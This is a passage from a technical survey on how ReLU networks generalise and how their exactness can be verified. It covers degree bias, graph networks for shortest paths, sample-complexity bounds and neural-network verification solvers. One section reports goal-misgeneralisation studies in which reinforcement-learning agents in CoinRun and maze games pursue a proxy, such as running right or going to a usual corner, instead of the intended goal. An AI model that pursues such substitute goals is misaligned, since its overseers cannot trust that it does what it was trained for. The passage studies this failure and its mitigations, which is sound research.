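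This preference for short products is easiest to explain in a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. With d input bits and a suitable activation function, the squared correlation between a random neuron and a product of k bits is on the order of d^(−k). Longer products therefore need larger output weights. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero reaches the solution with the smallest weights, so it uses short products wherever they fit the data.

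The theorems cover only simple models:

| Model | Evidence for the minimum-degree bias |
|---|---|
| Random features, suitable activation function | Proof for targets that depend on a fixed number of bits, as the numbers of neurons and inputs grow |
| Random features with ReLU | Weaker bias, because products of three bits have no clear priority over products of four |
| Linear networks with one weight per input in each layer | Proof for linear targets with one constant bit and small starting weights |
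| Fully connected linear networks with two layers | Proof for the same case, with a further condition on the starting weights |
| Feedforward network with four hidden layers | Experiments show a partial bias, with some leakage |
| Transformer that can attend to all positions | Experiments show a strong bias |

The linear networks have no activation function, so they can compute only affine functions. If a bit is always 1 in the training data, its contribution is the same as adding a constant. Training fits this contribution with the output layer's constant before the other weights have grown, so the network's output barely depends on the bit. For an ordinary ReLU network in which all layers train, the bias has been observed in experiments and can vary with the settings. For example, large step sizes can increase the leakage.

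The bias can also disappear. When the target was the parity of four bits and the input contained no others, a transformer almost recovered the true function even though one bit was constant in training. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought the bias back. Transformers that can attend only to earlier positions, and receive no explicit position information, learned x₀x₁ with a leakage of 0.55 when x₀ was constant, but about zero when x₁ was constant.

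The bias toward low-degree functions helps explain why networks trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues study a version of this problem in which the number of input bits is fixed but training strings contain at most r ones. For example, if the target is the parity of two bits, written as 0 and 1, and training omits the string 11, the lowest-degree function that fits is the sum of the bits, s. It returns 2 on 11 instead of 0. The exact network computes s − 2 ReLU(s − 1), but its second neuron, ReLU(s − 1), outputs 0 on every training string, like the extra neuron on the unit square.

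For three bits and at most two ones, the lowest-degree function that matches parity is s(2 − s), where s is the number of ones. It returns −3 on 111 instead of 1. When the limit is r ones, the error on strings with r + 1 ones is 2ʳ. Trained networks don't follow this function exactly, but in experiments on 15 bits, the weight on the full parity fell and the weight on shorter products rose as the limit was lowered.

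*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if some coordinates are always 1 in training, the minimum-degree interpolator doesn't depend on them. If it did, replacing them with 1 would give a lower-degree function that fits the same data. The interpolator therefore fails to recover any target that depends on those coordinates.

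The same bias can make training easier if the examples come in a suitable order. Abbe and colleagues trained a network first on 30-bit strings with at most one 1, then on strings with at most two 1s, and so on up to 30. The network learned the parity of all 30 bits, but failed when trained on examples in the ordinary order, even with 100,000 of them. To use this method, the trainer must know which value of each bit counts as 0 and must have enough strings with few 1s, which are rare among random strings.

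### Building the algorithm's steps into the network

One remedy is to build the nonlinear steps of an algorithm into the architecture, so that training only has to find linear ones. Graph neural networks allow this for graph algorithms. Each node stores one or more numbers and updates them in rounds, using the numbers at neighbouring nodes and the lengths of the connecting edges. All nodes share one small ReLU network for the update, so the same weights can be applied to graphs of any size.

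The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths needs only additions and minima. If a graph network already takes the minimum over neighbours, the ReLU network inside it only has to learn to add a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. This function is linear, so a trained network can extrapolate it. Many graph networks sum the messages from neighbours instead. The inner network would then have to learn a nonlinear function to reproduce the minimum, and it is unlikely to extrapolate that function.

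Xu and colleagues tested this idea on shortest paths in 2020. Networks with a built-in minimum had much lower errors on unfamiliar graphs than networks that used sums, although both did well on graphs like the training data. For a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, they proved that a network with a built-in maximum learns the correct function. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, identical features at all nodes, and enough variety in the training graphs. Training only on cycles doesn't provide enough variety, because every node of a cycle has exactly two edges.

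A designer can also build the nonlinear step into the input. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network must compute forces that depend on the distances between the objects. When Xu and colleagues supplied those force terms as inputs, the network only had to add them up, and its predictions for new masses and distances improved. In both cases, the designer has to know which nonlinear step the task needs.

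### A sparsity penalty for shortest paths

Even a network with a built-in minimum can fit the training graphs but contain extra neurons that cause errors on other graphs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, rule this out by adding η times the number of nonzero parameters to the loss, for a small constant η. The same penalty would rule out the extra term ReLU(x₁ − 1) in the unit square example, because that term adds parameters without improving the fit.

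The main theorem concerns a network trained to carry out K rounds of the shortest-path algorithm. The training set must include certain small graphs, most of them single paths with K + 1 edges. Suppose these graphs have M reachable nodes in total and η is small enough. If the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, with ε smaller than η, then on a graph of any size, its output at each node lies between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct K-round distance. The theorem assumes non-negative edge lengths whose sum is smaller than the number that stands for "no path yet".

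The proof has three steps:

1. **Count the parameters.** With L rounds available in the network and m layers in each inner network, mL + mK + K nonzero parameters are enough for the exact algorithm, and the training graphs can't be fitted well with fewer. For K = L = m = 2, that is ten.
2. **Simplify the network.** With so few parameters, the network has no room for anything except a chain of K updates. Each one adds a multiple of the edge length to the stored number, takes the minimum over neighbours, and multiplies the result by a constant.
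3. **Determine the constants.** The training paths have different edge lengths, so wrong constants would cause noticeable errors on at least one of them.

The theorem gives a guarantee about a trained network if its loss is low enough, but doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach that loss. Like description length, the number of nonzero parameters changes in jumps as the weights vary, so the experiments used an L1 penalty instead. Nerem and colleagues report that a network trained this way to carry out two rounds reached a loss low enough for the theorem to apply.

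They tested networks with and without the penalty on sparse random graphs. To compute six rounds, they applied each two-round network three times. The table shows the relative error in per cent:

| Nodes | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, L1 penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

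The penalty matters most when the network runs repeatedly, because small errors accumulated over the six rounds without it. The penalty kept the error below half a per cent even at 1,000 nodes, though the error never reached zero.

The trained weights also showed that the network multiplied distances and edge lengths by the same constant in the first round and undid the scaling in the second. These weights differ from the obvious construction but carry out the same algorithm.

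### Discrete states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, prevent small errors from accumulating by allowing only a finite set of states. Their model is a graph network with an attention mechanism, and it has three restrictions:

- After every step, the model rounds the information at each node and edge to one of a fixed set of states.
- Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. If it averaged over all its neighbours, the effect of any one of them would shrink as graphs grew.
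- Edge lengths and distances stay outside the states. The model can use them to choose between equally good neighbours, and can change them only through a few fixed operations, such as adding one number to another.

During training, the model also received the correct state after every step of the algorithm, a stronger version of the intermediate labels that make parity learnable.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the model on random graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs with up to 1,600. The six tasks included breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. In all five training runs, the model got every node of every test graph right on all six tasks. On shortest paths in graphs with 1,600 nodes, a standard graph network got 84.5 per cent of nodes right, but it didn't get every node right in any graph.

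One can also prove that a trained model is correct on graphs of any size, because there are only finitely many cases to check. The number of states is finite, and a node's next state depends only on its current state, the states of its edges and the one message it receives. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every case by hand for their trained models, along with the rule for choosing a neighbour. All of them matched the original algorithm, so the models carry it out correctly on every graph.

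They don't guarantee that training will produce such a model. Without labels for the intermediate steps, none of their models learned breadth-first search perfectly. The best ones used their states to number the nodes by distance from the start, so a model with k states failed on nodes more than k steps away.

The two approaches leave different parts of the algorithm to training:

| | Built in | Learned |
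|---|---|---|
| Nerem and colleagues | The minimum over neighbours, one update rule for all nodes, the number of rounds, a preference for few parameters | How to combine distances and edge lengths |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | A finite set of states, one message per node, comparison of numbers, a list of operations, the number of steps, labels for every step | Which state follows which, which neighbour to choose, when to use each operation |

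Neither model is a plain feedforward ReLU network. The results show that trained networks can extrapolate to much larger inputs, but only when the architecture's designer already knows the algorithm, or at least its general form.

### Running right instead of reaching the coin

When a network controls behaviour, several goals may fit the training data equally well. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained feedforward networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

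The agents played well in new levels of the same kind. When the coin was somewhere else, they generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward on every training level, just as the two functions on the unit square have the same loss. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

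Agents with the same architecture went for the coin far more often when only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, so the failure wasn't due to a limit on what the network could represent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

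A little variety in the training data isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large.

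It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone what an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

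Training can also favour one visible feature over another. Agents trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in the training data made either choice correct. The agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so they mostly followed colour instead of shape.

Some later work changes the training method instead of relying on enough varied levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps learning, without reward information, on levels with moved coins, and reports that it generalises to the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training sets in which only a few levels distinguish the intended goal from its substitute, although most levels in later use do. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. If one training level in 1,000 has a misplaced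 coin, always running right lowers the average reward by at most 0.1 per cent, so ordinary training gives little incentive to correct it. But the regret on that level is as large as possible, so a method that minimises the largest regret has to account for it. This method can't help if no training level distinguishes the two goals.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behaviour in new situations can be predicted from its training history and its behaviour in familiar situations. The history matters because developers train current AI systems in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. If the data in a later stage don't distinguish between two goals, the earlier stages may determine which one the system pursues.

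## Checking whether a trained network is exact everywhere

A trained network can be wrong even inside its training range, in a region so small that random tests miss it. Suppose a network computes max(x, y) exactly on the unit square, apart from three extra neurons that add

2000 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 4000 ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 2000 ReLU(x − 0.501)

to its output. This sum is a spike. It rises from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5005, falls back to 0 at x = 0.501, and is zero everywhere else. A random point of the square lands in this strip with probability 0.001, so 1,000 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 99 per cent chance of finding the error takes about 4,600 tests.

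In general, if n random tests find no error, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network is wrong on at most a fraction 3/n of inputs. That fraction never reaches zero, and more inputs leave more room for errors to hide. If s₁, …, s_d are spikes of height 1 in d different coordinates, the neuron

ReLU(s₁ + … + s_d − (d − 1))

is nonzero only where all the spikes overlap. With ten inputs and strips 0.001 wide, that is a fraction 10⁻³⁰ of the cube.

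### How many samples accuracy at every input requires

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, used such spikes to prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm. The target is an unknown ReLU network with d inputs on the unit cube, k ≥ 2 hidden layers of width up to 3d, and no weight larger than c in absolute value. The learner may choose its sample points one by one, using the answers so far. If it guarantees an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, whatever the target, it needs at least

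(2 · c^(k+1) · (3d)^(k−1))^d

samples. With two hidden layers and c = 1, this is (6d)^d:

| Inputs | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 24.3 million |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The reason is that if the cube is divided into more boxes than there are samples, at least one box contains no sample. If the learner receives the answer 0 every time, it can't tell whether the target is zero everywhere or has a spike in that box. The limits on depth, width and weights determine how tall the spike can be. A tester who sees only a network's outputs faces the same problem.

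Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound, using the fact that limiting a network's weights limits its slope. Suppose the difference between network and target changes by at most 5 times the largest change in any input coordinate. If the two agree at the centre of every box of side 0.004, they differ by at most 0.01 anywhere. Checking every centre takes 250 tests for one input variable, 62,500 for two and about 10²⁴ for ten.

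If just the average squared error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d. But an error bound that holds at every input of a domain also holds for every distribution on that domain, which a bound on the average does not guarantee.

The lower bound is for the worst case over all networks of a given shape, and it may not apply when we know more about the target. For example, if the target is known to be a polynomial in one variable of degree below m, then m samples determine it.

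### The theory-to-practice gap

Approximation theorems often state how fast the error can fall as a network grows. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that, for certain classes of functions that networks approximate well, no algorithm that works from samples can match this rate. If n weights can achieve an error of 1/n² for such a class, training on n samples cannot achieve the same rate. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the result to neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions.

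Berner and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε. Both grow like (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of inputs, so with ten inputs, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as many samples.

Experiments had suggested such a gap before the proof. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained networks on functions with strong approximation theorems and found that the networks did relatively poorly. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, a method that recovers a function from few samples by assuming it combines only a few simple terms. They also proved that a suitable training strategy could close the gap by matching, though not improving on, the best existing methods.

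In 2022, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. In another 8,640 runs, they trained networks to match randomly generated target networks with one or three inputs. The largest errors were again well above the average ones, and came from spikes in the target that fell between samples.

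### Testing every input

These limits apply to someone who sees only the network's outputs at chosen points. Having the weights, or a finite list of possible inputs, makes more checks possible.

If the domain is finite, the simplest check is to run the network on every input. There are about a million strings of 20 bits and a billion strings of 30 bits, which is manageable for a small network. Each extra bit doubles the work, so 60 bits would take a billion times as long as 30. A 32-bit number has 4.3 billion possible values, and a pair of them has 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

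The structure of a network can reduce the number of inputs to test. A convolutional network for one step of the Game of Life computes each new cell from only nine cells, so testing all 2⁹ = 512 combinations shows whether it is exact on boards of any size, apart from cells at the edge.

An exhaustive test also includes the machine's rounding errors, but its result holds only for the hardware and software that ran it.

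### Comparing region by region

If the target is piecewise linear, a finite check can cover infinitely many real inputs. The input space can be divided into finitely many regions where the network and the target are both affine, and they agree throughout a region exactly when their coefficients match there.

Suppose training to compute max(x, y) on the unit square has produced these four neurons:

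h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x − y), h₃ = ReLU(y − x), h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1.98),

with the output ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) + h₄. Four neurons have 16 on-off patterns, but only six occur on a region with positive area. For each pattern, one writes down the affine function the network computes and subtracts the maximum:

| Region | Neurons on | Network | max(x, y) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > y, x + y < 0 | h₂ | (x − y)/2 | x | −(x + y)/2 |
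| y > x, x + y < 0 | h₃ | (y − x)/2 | y | −(x + y)/2 |
| x > y, 0 < x + y < 1.98 | h₁, h₂ | x | x | 0 |
| y > x, 0 < x + y < 1.98 | h₁, h₃ | y | y | 0 |
| x > y, x + y > 1.98 | h₁, h₂, h₄ | 2x + y − 1.98 | x | x + y − 1.98 |
| y > x, x + y > 1.98 | h₁, h₃, h₄ | x + 2y − 1.98 | y | x + y − 1.98 |

On the unit square, the network is wrong only in the triangle next to the corner (1, 1), where h₄ is on. This triangle covers 0.02 per cent of the square, so 1,000 random tests would all miss it with probability 0.82. The top two rows, which lie outside the square, show that the network also fails when x + y is negative, as networks often do outside their training range.

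Here the network and the maximum both change slope along x = y. If one of the neurons switched on along x = 1.01y instead, the thin wedge between the two lines would need its own row.

The check also gives the size of the error, which is often more useful than a yes or no because trained weights are rarely exactly right. An affine function on a bounded region is largest at a corner, so the largest error on the square is 0.02, at (1, 1). If the correct outputs are whole numbers and the error stays below 1/2, rounding the output makes it exact.

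The amount of computation needed depends on the number of regions. A trained network usually has far fewer than the 2ˢ regions that s neurons allow, but the number still grows quickly with the number of inputs. A hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions and a ten-dimensional one into up to 1.9 × 10¹³.

### Why checking is hard in general

Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies a list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. One can search for errors in a trained network by solving a problem of this kind, in which the trained network is joined to a network constructed to compute the target and the two outputs are required to differ by at least ε.

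An error is easy to confirm if the on-off state of every neuron is known. With those states fixed, the network is affine, so a linear program can find an input that has that pattern and produces the error, or show that none exists. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) credits Sälzer and Lange with using this argument to repair a flaw in the original proof, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

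Three neurons are enough to show why finding the error can be hard. The partition problem, which is NP-complete, asks whether a list of positive whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each bit string selects some of the numbers. Let z be the sum of the selected numbers and H half the total. The network

ReLU(z − H + 1) − 2 ReLU(z − H) + ReLU(z − H − 1)

is 1 if z = H and 0 at every other whole number. For the list 2, 3, 7, 8, H is 10, and the string 1001 gives 1 because 2 + 8 = 10. So this network is zero on every bit string exactly when no equal split exists. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) uses the partition problem to prove that deciding whether a small ReLU network always outputs 0 is NP-hard.

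With real inputs, setting every input to 1/2 would also give z = H. A second output can rule this out by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. On [0, 1], each term is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring the second output to be zero forces every input to be a bit.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that checking whether two networks are equal on all real inputs takes polynomial time if both have one hidden layer. The difference between two such networks changes slope only along whole hyperplanes. If the changes along each hyperplane cancel, the difference is affine, and n + 1 suitable test points show whether it is zero. For any larger fixed number of hidden layers, the paper proves that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether two networks differ is NP-complete. The one-layer method can't be used to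 check networks for max_n when n ≥ 3, because they need at least two hidden layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for two hidden layers, but only for typical weights and a restricted "bottleneck" shape.

Allowing a small tolerance does not make the general problem easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks differ by less than ε on every input is also coNP-complete.

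### Solvers and the sizes they handle

A solver searches for an error without listing every region. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers and the rest can be any real numbers. For a neuron with input z between −M and M, output h and on-off state a, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ma, h ≤ z + M(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises the difference between the network and the target.

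Trying every pattern is infeasible, since 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. Solvers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. Where x and y are both at most 0.9 in the example above, x + y − 1.98 is at most −0.18, so h₄ is off and needs no separate cases. The solver splits a region only if the bounds don't settle the answer. Reluplex, a solver based on satisfiability methods, also delays splitting by first ignoring the ReLU constraints and trying to solve the linear part alone (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

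An annual competition measures what such tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results were:

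| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Logic formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | The whole unit cube | 100 of 100 |
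| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to single images | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | not stated | thousands | Small changes to single images | 38 of 60 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. In 2017, checks on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

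The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The solver handled VGG16, probably because most neurons stay either on or off under small changes to a single image. That result doesn't cover other images. The results closest to showing exactness everywhere cover a whole domain, but apart from the artificial logic formulas, they are for networks with at most six inputs. Even in those cases, the properties checked were inequalities, such as an output staying below a given number. The competition's new file format also allows queries about several networks at once, which is useful for comparing a trained network with a constructed one.

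Solvers can give wrong answers. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. Many tools also analyze the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that this difference can change the verdict on inputs very close to the limit.

### Proofs based on how the network works

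A check can be much shorter if it uses the algorithm inside the network. For example, a network constructed to find the largest of 64 numbers by tournament makes 63 comparisons, each with three neurons. The comparisons can come out in any combination, so the network has at least 2⁶³ regions. But each comparison has only four regions when checked separately, so 252 small checks, four per comparison, prove the whole network exact.

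If each comparison in a trained tournament is off by at most δ, the six rounds together are off by at most 6δ. The true error may be much smaller, because errors can cancel, but the short proof only gives a bound for the worst case, in which they all add up.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off on 151 small transformers without ReLU layers, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the inputs, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

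Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 per cent |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 per cent |
| Also group together numbers well below the maximum | 2²¹ | 70.2 per cent |
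| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2²¹ | 34.9 per cent |

The check only needs to cover lists with at most three different numbers because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right for each of the smaller numbers separately, it is also right for mixtures of them. Checking only these lists cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The proven accuracy falls because the proof assumes the worst order for each list.

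The gap between 70.2 and 34.9 per cent arises because the proof adds the worst cases for separate parts of the network, even when those cases cannot occur together. Suppose one part contributes −y and another +y, with y between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −63. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

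Small errors without a known pattern are still hard to bound in a proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error in the product of these matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They expect similar difficulties in larger networks.

Among proofs of the same length, those based on a simplified explanation closer to the network's actual weights gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to judge explanations of how a network works.

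None of the shorter proofs shows that a network is exact. The exhaustive check shows that the average network fails on about 13,000 lists. A network with that accuracy would still have a 45 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests.

### Which check suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The network is rarely wrong on inputs from a known source | Random tests from that source | Rare errors, and any change of source |
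| It is exact on every bit string or grid point | Exhaustive testing | The number of inputs |
| It equals a piecewise linear target on a whole region | Comparison region by region, with weights as exact fractions | The number of regions |
| Its error never exceeds ε on a bounded region | A mixed-integer or satisfiability solver | Exponential time in the worst case |
| It is right on at least a stated share of a very large domain | A proof based on its mechanism | Loose bounds where the mechanism is unclear |

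Random tests and a solver's search for counterexamples are a sensible first step, because a single wrong output disproves exactness and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If neither finds a counterexample, the claim still needs one of the complete checks. For important results, a second solver, or a proof that a separate program can verify, guards against errors in the first tool.
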